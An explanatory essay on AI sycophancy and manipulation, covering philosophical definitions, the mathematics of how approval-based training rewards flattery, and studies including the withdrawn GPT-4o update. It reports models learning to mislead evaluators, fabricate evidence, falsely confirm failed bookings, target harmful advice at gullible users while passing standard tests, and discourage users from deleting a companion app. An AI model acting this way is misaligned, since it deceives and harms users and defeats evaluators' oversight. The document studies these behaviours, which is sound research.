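Philosophers within each group disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. In Claudia Mills' account of manipulation as trickery, the manipulator knows that the reasons they offer are bad. Anne Barnhill's account mentions only the effect, which is that someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of what they should be, typically against that person's interests. Among those who focus on hidden influence, Susser and his co-authors require intention, while Alan Ware requires only that the target doesn't understand how the influence works. Some pressure accounts describe the pressure as deliberate and calculated.

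Marcia Baron takes a middle position. She thinks a manipulator must want to get their way and be reckless about how, but need not be aware of this. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, whose extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her make them feel guilty, though she has no conscious wish for that. Michael Klenk requires even less. He thinks manipulators are careless about whether their methods give other people good reasons to do what the manipulators want.

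The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies these views to a program that tries many versions of a website and keeps whichever holds people's attention longest. The program could end up using tricks that we would call manipulative if a designer had chosen them. Some philosophers would say the program manipulates only in a loose sense. Others would say its designer manipulates people by not taking enough care. The second view fits training on human feedback well. A developer who knows that raters reward flattery, and trains on their ratings without correcting for it, is careless in Klenk's sense even if no one wanted the model to flatter.

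### Accounts written for AI

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four dimensions on which definitions of AI manipulation can differ: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It doesn't combine them into a definition of its own.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. A model trained on ratings has this incentive, because a pleased rater may give a higher score. But the model may not act on it, for example because it never produced flattery during training.

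Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand its behaviour as reasoning or planning towards some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind. We can look for intent by seeing whether the system adapts when its behaviour stops working. If a chatbot stopped complimenting a user who distrusted compliments and began agreeing with her opinions instead, that would be some evidence of intent. But the chatbot might also have learned the switch by association, as dogs may learn which box to avoid.

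Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires covertness. In their view, influence that people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. This seems too simple, since it would count a child's nagging as coercion.

Judging harm requires comparing how the person fared with how they would have fared otherwise. This comparison is hard because people's views also change without AI, and which changes count as harmful is often a political question.

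Carroll and colleagues see a problem with requiring intent in a definition of manipulation, because there is no agreed way to measure it. They also see a problem with leaving intent out, because an accidental act during training could then count as manipulation, even if the system never repeated it.

Kirk and colleagues use the term "social reward hacking" for an AI's use of social cues to earn rewards at the expense of users' well-being. The concept combines two older ideas. Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up. Social engineering means winning someone's trust to get money or private information, as fraudsters do. The AI's rewards can be good ratings, longer conversations or more personal information. Kirk and colleagues include both flattery and emotional tactics that stop people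 from leaving. Replika's companion chatbots, for example, have tried to dissuade users from deleting the app.

The concept requires harm to well-being but not covertness, so it can apply to people who know that a companion flatters them and enjoy it. The harm is hard to see in one conversation. Praising one weak essay might do no harm, but praising weak essays every week could stop a student from learning to write.

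### Law and company policy

Recent definitions also differ on intent. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. This definition covers a chatbot with secret instructions to sell something, but it fits flattery less clearly, because a model that learned from ratings to flatter may have no further objective to hide.

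The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the relevant article, which covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate, despite the word "purposefully". *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that courts could infer a system's intention from its designers' aims or the product's purpose, or could rely on harm that someone should have foreseen, as they do in negligence cases. The ban also requires actual or likely significant harm, so it is unlikely to cover a kind comment about a user's essay.

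Google DeepMind (2025) added "harmful manipulation" to the risks for which it monitors its models. The definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists this risk under misuse, so a model that flatters millions of users without anyone misusing it would seem to fall outside the category. In separate research, however, Google DeepMind (2026) measures both a model's propensity to manipulate and how effectively it does so.

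### A definition without intent

Someone deciding how far to trust a display may care less about the intent behind it than about why it keeps appearing. This suggests another definition, under which a display is manipulative if it persists because of the response it draws, whether or not it is accurate, and the receiver would respond differently if they knew this.

A display can persist through evolution, learning or training. The accidental act that troubled Carroll's team doesn't count as manipulation, because a compliment that a model produces once and never repeats has not persisted. The condition about truth resembles Klenk's idea of carelessness, but it can apply even when nobody is careless. The last condition is close to Alan Strudler's idea that manipulation works only because the person being manipulated is unaware of how it works.

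The table applies this "persistence definition" and four of the other accounts to five cases.

| Case | Functional deception | Hidden influence | Intentional trickery | Pressure | Persistence definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner brow raise | No, if it is only a cue | Yes, if intent isn't required | No evidence | No | Probably not |
| Begging under a person's gaze | Only if the dog isn't hungry | No | No evidence | Mild | Usually not |
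| Guilty look | Yes, if an innocent dog gets off more lightly | Yes, if intent isn't required | No evidence | Possibly | Yes, if it persists because it softens owners |
| Leading a rival to an empty box | Yes | Yes, if intent isn't required | Unsettled | No | Yes, with a rival who could choose another box |
| Chatbot praising a weak essay | Yes, if training rewarded such praise | Often, if intent isn't required | Unsettled | No | Yes, if the writer would otherwise discount the praise |

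Influence isn't manipulative just because people don't notice it. People may care more for a dog without realising that its raised brows affected them, but sunshine can also make people generous without their noticing, and sunshine isn't manipulative. An account of manipulation as hidden influence also has to consider why the influence exists. If dogs raise their brows because they are moving their eyes, people's responses don't sustain the movement.

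Begging is the opposite case, since anyone can see what the dog wants. When the dog is hungry, only the pressure account clearly counts begging as manipulation, as it does a teenager's nagging for a phone. Most people who feed a begging dog already know that dogs beg because it works, so the persistence definition usually excludes begging.

Whether a dog's guilty look counts as manipulation depends largely on whether it softens scoldings, which nobody has tested well. It also depends on what the look means. It may be honest as a plea not to be hurt, but it misleads an owner who takes it as a confession. Searcy and Nowicki would judge its meaning by how the owner responds.

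The last two cases depend on intent. The dogs that led a competitive partner to an empty box misled her whatever they understood, but they tricked her intentionally only if they meant her to expect food there. (She was following the experimenters' script and would have gone to the box anyway, so the table specifies a rival who could choose.) Similarly, two chatbots could give a student the same undeserved compliment, one because it had worked out that this would please her and the other out of habit. Only the first would be tricking her intentionally, though she would be wrong to believe either.

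Intent still helps predict what a model will do when compliments stop working. A model that plans how to please people may try something else, while one that compliments out of habit may continue. But a student can discount a model's praise without knowing which kind she is using.

The persistence definition misses some influence that people can't resist. Kirk and colleagues describe a blogger who knew a chatbot was a language model but still fell in love with it and felt powerless to stop. If knowing why the chatbot was so charming would have made no difference, the definition excludes this case, which could still be social reward hacking. The definition is therefore more useful for identifying misplaced trust than for covering everything people call manipulation.

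Manipulation is also a matter of degree, because few signals are completely unrelated to the truth. A chatbot might praise nine in ten good essays and six in ten bad ones. Researchers could tell half of a group of students these figures and see whether they revised their essays more than the other students did. If so, the other students would have been relying too much on the praise.

### Charm and politeness

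One objection to the persistence definition is that it condemns ordinary good manners. Hosts tell guests it is lovely to see them because guests like to hear it, whether or not it is true. People dress up for interviews even though a smart outfit is poor evidence of what they are like at work. Cohen calls manipulation a "social lubricant", and Sarah Buss argues that courtship often involves behaviour we could fairly call manipulative.

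The condition about knowledge excludes most of these cases. Guests already know that hosts greet nearly everyone warmly, and they wouldn't leave if reminded of it. Interviewers expect candidates to dress up. A polite greeting mainly conveys goodwill, which hosts often feel even when they aren't delighted to see a guest.

Under this definition, some charm still counts as manipulation. That seems fair for a salesman whose customer might buy less on learning that he is equally friendly to anyone with money, but harsh for a dinner guest who praises every meal, even if the cook would stop making a bad dish on finding out. The best reply is that manipulation need not be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view that circumstances can defeat or outweigh a presumption against manipulation. Sparing a cook's feelings may well be such a circumstance. However, "manipulation"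 usually implies disapproval, and a definition that includes tactful guests weakens that implication.

A chatbot that opens with "Great question!" is being polite in much the same way as the host, at least to users who know that it says this about almost every question. Telling a student that her weak essay is ready to hand in is different, because she asked in order to find out whether it was. If she knew that the chatbot told nearly everyone the same thing, she would probably keep working on the essay.

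## How can training on approval reward a social cue instead of good work?

A chatbot can learn to tell a student that her weak essay is ready to hand in, even if nobody wants it to. The mathematics of fitting a reward model and then training the chatbot on its scores shows how praise can earn part of the reward, and when it can replace better work.

### From choices to scores

Suppose a rater compares two answers, A and B, to the same question. The usual assumption is that

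P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here P is the chance that the rater picks A, r(A) and r(B) are the rewards (scores) of the two answers, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The right-hand side is called the logistic function of the difference in rewards. If the rewards are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer. If A's reward is one point higher, the rater picks A 73 per cent of the time, and if it is three points higher, the rater picks A 95 per cent of the time. Developers fit the rewards to raters' past choices.

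Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the aim of the next step, in which developers train the chatbot itself, as maximising

average r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(π, π_base)

In this formula, x is a question, y is an answer and r(x, y) is the answer's reward. The chatbot in training is represented by π, its probability of giving each possible answer, and π_base is the same chatbot before this training. The average is over the answers that π gives. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_base and is zero if the two are identical. A larger β means more pressure, because the penalty for moving counts for less.

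In the ideal case, training multiplies the chance of each answer by e^(β × r), then rescales the chances so that they add up to one. High-scoring answers become more common, but an answer that the starting model never gives still has a chance of zero.

### Why flattery can be the better buy

Suppose raters' choices lead to the reward

r = q + 0.5s

where q is the quality of an answer and s is the amount of flattery in it. A plain answer with q = 2 and s = 0 scores 2.0. A somewhat worse answer with q = 1.5 and s = 2 scores 2.5. The difference is 0.5, and 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) is about 0.62, so raters pick the flattering answer about 62 per cent of the time. They do so even though a unit of quality counts twice as much with them as a unit of flattery.

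Now suppose that a unit of quality takes four units of effort to produce and a unit of flattery takes one. Four units of effort then produce either one unit of quality, which adds 1 point, or four units of flattery, which add 2. Quality would raise the score more for the same effort only if raters valued a unit of it more than four times as much as a unit of flattery.

The training formula includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For making a feature appear in every answer, the penalty is ln(1/p), where ln is the natural logarithm and p is the share of the starting model's answers that already have the feature. If one answer in ten already contains an extra unit of flattery, the penalty for putting it in all of them is 2.3. If one in ten thousand contains an extra unit of quality, the penalty is 9.2, four times as large.

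If the two features occur independently, training with β at 6 would raise the share of answers containing the flattery from 10 to 69 per cent, but the share with the extra quality from 0.01 to only 4 per cent. With β at 12, each would appear in more than nine answers in ten. In this example, stronger training eventually makes both features common, but flattery becomes common first.

Real raters would probably tire of compliments, so the example may overstate the reward for flattery by assuming that a fifth compliment adds as much approval as the first. Raters might also give flattery no weight at all, which researchers can check.

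### Do raters reward agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known check in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset of human choices. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's stated beliefs. They then fitted a logistic formula like the one above, with a weight for each feature, to predict which answer people had chosen.

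The formula predicted 71.3 per cent of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. That corresponds to a weight of roughly 0.24, half the weight of flattery in the worked example. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

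So these raters rewarded both agreement and truth. Rewarding agreement isn't necessarily a fault, because users are often right, and when they are, a rater should prefer the answer that agrees with them.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in three sets of human choices, including the Anthropic data. An AI grader judged whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one.

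| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. In the Anthropic data, raters favoured agreement with valid factual claims much more than agreement with invalid moral ones, which weakens the idea that people simply prefer agreement. Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred answers that resisted invalid moral claims. The worrying result comes from Chatbot Arena, where users favoured agreement most when it was least justified.

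A conjecture by Shapira and colleagues might explain this. They suggest that people who rate answers to their own questions share any misconception in the question, so an agreeing answer looks correct to them. Chatbot Arena's voters rate answers to their own questions. But the three datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so comparing them can't show whether the conjecture is right. A researcher could test it by having both the people who asked the questions and strangers rate the same pairs of answers.

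If most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn to score agreement highly even when the user is wrong. To see how often reward models favour agreement with a user who is wrong, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored all the replies with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

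The reward models therefore gave higher scores to truthful replies on most questions, so training should make a chatbot more truthful on those questions. Shapira and colleagues tested this by having a chatbot write several replies and keeping the one with the highest score, which imitates the effect of training. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward model gave higher scores to agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. Overall, the chatbot was more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

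Sharma and colleagues had earlier found similarly mixed results. When they used the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot from 2023, to select answers or train a model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They got more truthful answers when they added a request for truthfulness to the conversation and selected answers with the same reward model. The original scores had therefore not always favored the most truthful answer available.

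### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

None of this shows that training makes people approve of worse work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested that with human evaluators. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. The researchers trained models for both tasks with RLHF and asked people to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which.

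The 35 people who judged the story answers had three minutes for each judgement, and the 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes. Both groups earned more when they judged correctly. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, far more than most people can read in three minutes.

Approval rose in all three versions of the experiment, while correctness barely changed. People also approved more of the wrong answers.

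| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model based on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. Both versions of the story model made up evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing, and its arguments no longer switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so the students relied on running a few tests of their own. Faulty programs often passed these tests, even though the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's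 and wrote slightly more tests for them.

For a while, this looked like the clearest evidence that ordinary training on approval teaches models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then examined the study's code and found that it cut the stories off so early that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 per cent of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward model received none of the story. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model picked the same option, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

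In the terms of the worked example, the model could produce almost no quality with the stories cut, and the reward model could reward almost none without seeing them, which left only persuasion to reward. Chandna and colleagues restored the stories for both models, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they put the cuts back but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore also depended on something besides the missing text.

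The critique also has limits, since Chandna and colleagues retrained only the version based on Chatbot Arena votes and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. Wen's team told Chandna's team that limited information was part of the design, because real raters often lack information too. That is a fair point about raters, but the 2024 paper did not mention the cuts. Chandna and colleagues also found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut short, but they did not test whether this changed the outcome.

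The critique doesn't change the finding that people in the experiment approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. But the training was unusual, so the figures are a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. They better support a narrower claim, that training makes a model more persuasive when it can't do the task and its reward doesn't depend on doing it.

### Singling out the users who can be swayed

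A chatbot may have notes on a user from earlier conversations, but it usually has no such information about paid raters. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a model trains on users' thumbs up and thumbs down and can also tell users apart.

A language model, usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, simulated all of the users and rated the chatbot, which was another copy of the same model. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones. They did this in four settings: talking about personal problems, booking tickets and tables, advising on a risky choice, and discussing politics.

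Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking system failed, the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through, which pleased users who couldn't see the error. It told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that taking a small hit before a critic's visit was a great idea. In the advice setting, it learned to leave out the drawbacks of harmful choices, because simulated users who made those choices had a good time and rated the rest of the conversation highly.

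At first, every simulated user rewarded such answers. In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then limited this to 2 per cent of users, whom they called "gameable". They also gave the chatbot notes on each user's character. The chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to the gameable users and decent advice to the rest. In one comparison, a man confessed to shouting at his kitchen staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the chatbot praised his courage and offered to look into the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff were weak and his wife should be more submissive.

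The researchers found that a very small group of users can shape how a model treats that group without worsening its behaviour towards everyone else. The experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward harmful advice, because the researchers assumed the 2 per cent figure and instructed the simulated gameable users to reward such advice. The notes made it easy for the model to tell which users were gameable, but in further tests, where half the users were gameable, subtle differences in a user's first message could be enough.

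Association alone could produce this behaviour, as in the earlier example of beginners and doctors. The behaviour is also hard to notice, because a model that behaves terribly with 2 per cent of users still behaves well in 98 per cent of conversations. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

Commercial models already respond to information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 of them a paragraph about an invented user, followed by a message in which that user made a doubtful claim. The paragraph increased unwarranted agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A paragraph about somebody else made little difference. The experiment shows that the models use the kind of information that would let them learn, through training,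 to pick out people who are easy to sway. It involved no training, and it doesn't show that the models did this.

Chandna and colleagues, one of whom was also a lead author on the simulated-user study, consider ratings from users more dangerous than ratings from paid annotators. They note that training on user feedback has already caused problems, the best known being the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

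### Does warmth bring agreement with it?

Raters might produce a sycophantic model even if they never reward agreement with a false claim. If they reward only a kind tone, the training might also make the model more likely to agree.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the link between tone and accuracy without training on approval. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style while keeping the content. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies and asked the models questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

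The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The range of 10 to 30 points in the paper's summary describes the worse cases. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to 11.9 when the user sounded sad. Apart from the smallest model, which lost some general knowledge, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable.

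Any retraining can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. These retrained models had error rates ranging from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. This suggests that warmth caused the extra errors.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and added a version that kept ChatGPT's original replies. Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. For instance, one model's score on school mathematics fell from 82 to 55 per cent after training on the original replies, and to 59 per cent after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch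 between the long, casual conversations used in training and the short questions used in testing.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Shi and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and about ten times as many conversations as the cold-style comparison. That comparison used much larger models, which may withstand retraining better. The cold style could also have hidden some damage, because direct, concise replies leave less room for error. Training large models on warm, cold and unchanged versions of the same data would help show how much each explanation contributes.

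On sycophancy in particular, the study by Shi and colleagues can't rule out that warmth does harm. Before any retraining, the models in their test chose an honest answer over a sycophantic one only 4 to 6 per cent of the time, so warmth had little room to lower that rate.

When the models were then trained on 4,803 examples closer to the test questions, most of the damage disappeared, and the warm version left scores on general knowledge and common misconceptions almost unchanged. But it lowered all three models' scores on a test of whether they contradict their own beliefs under pressure, by 9 to 23 points. A version that used warmth only for emotional support and a firmer tone elsewhere lowered two of those scores by 6 and 8 points and raised the third by 20. So training models to be warm about everything seems to make them somewhat less honest, even when the retraining does little other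 damage.

A reply can be warm without agreeing with the user. *FIGS* (2026) describes 50 pairs of replies that share a kind opening and the same reasoning, but one reply in each pair reaches the conclusion the facts support and the other sides with the user. It also gives examples of kind but critical replies that an older automatic scorer had marked as sycophantic. Some reported links between warmth and sycophancy may therefore be partly due to measurement error. Such error can't explain the main result of Ibrahim and colleagues, because they counted wrong answers to factual questions.

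Instructions can have a similar effect to training, though less reliably. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), models that played more agreeable characters were more sycophantic in 9 of 13 cases. But playing a character made most of the models less sycophantic overall, so even an agreeable character may be better than none.

### Rewarding kindness directly

The warmth experiments had models imitate kind replies. Two other experiments come closer to training on approval because they rewarded models for seeming kind, but in both, a program rather than a person gave the reward. Shi and colleagues rewarded one model mainly for empathy. It became more empathetic, but it recalled fewer facts and became less honest and slightly more sycophantic. They call this single run preliminary.

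In the larger experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for 20 admirable qualities, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the criteria still rewarded it. For example, those for social harmony gave credit to answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an AI judge that used these criteria, and another copy with criteria for the opposite quality.

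For all 20 qualities, the copy trained for the quality gave inappropriate agreement more often than the copy trained for its opposite. The average rates were 39.9 and 36.9 per cent, compared with 37.9 per cent for a model trained with neutral criteria. The gap grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3 after 1,000, so it might have kept growing with more training.

Three points is a modest difference, and the researchers had picked qualities likely to produce it. With 20 qualities picked at random, the gap went in both directions. Even so, the experiment shows that the process can still reward agreeing with people after they are removed from it, if whoever writes the criteria defines kindness carelessly.

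### What training creates and what it amplifies

According to Shapira and colleagues, the training step can amplify a preference for agreement but does not create it. In the ideal case, training multiplies the chance of each answer by some factor, so an answer that starts with zero chance stays at zero. When the pressure is light, the change also depends on how often the starting model agrees with a false claim. If it agrees a fraction p of the time, the change is proportional to p × (1 − p). With the same gap in reward, a model that agrees half the time will therefore shift about 13 times as much as one that agrees 2 per cent of the time.

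Models have some tendency to accommodate people even before they are trained on approval, because they learn from human writing, in which people soften bad news and tell white lies. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and accommodation go together in that writing, so training a model towards one also moves it towards the other. They also suggest that raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because all five models had been through post-training before it began.

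"Amplifies" can make the effect sound smaller than it is. The chatbot that Williams's team started with behaved almost entirely well in three of the four settings, and harmful answers became common only through repeated training. Suppose a model gives a certain kind of answer once in a thousand times, and each round of training multiplies the odds of that answer by five. After five rounds, it gives that answer about three times in four. The model already gave such answers occasionally, but a user who tried it before and after would reasonably say that training had created the habit.

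Training can also teach a learner when to use a behaviour it already has. The chatbot could presumably flatter people and recognise a description of a gullible person before Williams and colleagues trained it. The feedback taught it to flatter people described as gullible. Dogs may similarly have learned which people reward an upward look.

It is still uncertain how much ordinary approval training adds to what a model has already learned from human writing. None of these experiments trained a model on ratings that people gave as it learned. The rewards came from simulated users, AI judges, simple tests or reward models fitted to old choices, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined human choices but did not train a model on them. A more direct test would take a model with no preference training and train two copies of it on real human choices. One copy would train on all the choices, and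 the other on the same set minus those where people preferred an answer that agreed with a false claim over one that corrected it. If the two copies ended up equally sycophantic, those choices would not be the main cause, and researchers would have more reason to look at tone or at the human writing the model started from.

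## Do assistants in use win people over this way?

In April 2025, OpenAI began using users' ratings in a new way to train ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI withdrew the resulting model within days because it flattered people too much.

### The GPT-4o update

The model was a new version of GPT-4o, which ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff often test many small changes to training separately and then combine them in one update. During reinforcement learning, the model's answers are rewarded for several things at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like them.

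The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

The company gave no figures, but an invented example shows how small a change in weighting might be enough to reward flattery. Suppose the main signal subtracts one point for a flattering remark and users' ratings add two. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight and ratings have 20, the remark lowers the total reward by 0.4 points. If the split is 60 to 40, the remark raises the total by 0.2 points, so training makes such remarks more common, even though nobody decided to reward them.

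Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, felt its behaviour was slightly off. Some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk for a while, but none of the checks before release measured it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

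OpenAI finished releasing the model on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, so it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The model had complimented people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and called the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

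Users' approval therefore mattered both as a reward in training and as a reason to release the model. The evidence about the release is much stronger, because OpenAI states outright that it released the model because of users' reactions. Its explanation of the training is an early assessment, and the company had changed several things at once. Repeating the training without the thumbs-up reward would show how much that reward contributed, but neither account mentions such a test.

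User feedback also helped end the update, which is odd if users had liked it. The trial may have been too small. Or people may enjoy compliments at first but come to doubt them after many more, especially once they compare notes and find that the assistant praises everyone's ideas. A thumbs up rates only a single answer, so it can't show that change.

### How often models take the user's side

OpenAI's accounts don't show how the flattery affected people. The best evidence on that comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user rather than a particular claim. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and a chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, it flatters them by contradicting them.

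The researchers first measured how often 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen approved of what users had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be wrong, so the human approval rate was zero by design. The models approved in 51 per cent of these cases.

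Those two gaps seem to be the source of the study's best-known result, that AI affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The figure makes sense only in percentage points, because a rate can't be 49 per cent higher than zero.

When users described harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models also approved in 47 per cent of the replies that gave a clear verdict, either approving or disapproving. A typical model gave a clear verdict on only about 1,430 of the 6,560 harmful statements. If it approved in 47 per cent of those, it approved of roughly one harmful act in ten overall.

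### What affirmation does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes in which the Reddit forum had found the writer at fault, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the other, participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to affirm people about as often as leading commercial models do, and another to disapprove.

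Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows how much the affirming replies changed these ratings compared with the critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply in a warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
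| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real quarrels, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. But a one-point change after a single short conversation is still large. In letters to the other person, 75 per cent of participants who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received affirming ones.

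Participants rated the affirming replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, had 6 to 9 per cent more trust in the model that gave them, and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. A developer who trained on these ratings, or chose between models by how often people returned, would favour the affirming model, even though it left people less willing to apologise.

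How right people felt and how willing they were to make amends depended on whose side the reply took. A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to either. This fits the earlier evidence that a reply can be kind without agreeing with the user. However, each participant read only one reply, and a warm tone might matter more over months.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show whether affirmation made people more stubborn or criticism made them more contrite. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. The live chats were about real quarrels, and nobody knew who had been right in them. Some participants had presumably done nothing wrong, and the critical chatbot may have talked them into an apology they didn't owe. The imagined quarrels are better evidence that affirmation misleads people, since many strangers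 had already judged those cases. All three experiments measured intentions straight after the conversation, not whether anyone went on to apologise.

### Did people notice the flattery?

Participants rated the affirming and critical AIs as equally objective, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). Many described the affirming model as fair or honest. One reason may be that the models rarely told people directly that they were right. For example, one user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

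Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, thinks users know that models flatter, but he was surprised that they didn't realise the flattery was making them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. His view is compatible with the ratings, because someone can know that chatbots flatter people in general and still miss it in a reply about their own quarrel. But a rating of objectivity is only indirect evidence of whether people noticed the flattery. A better test would be to ask participants what the same chatbot would have told the other person in the quarrel. Anyone who had noticed the flattery should expect the chatbot to take that person's side too.

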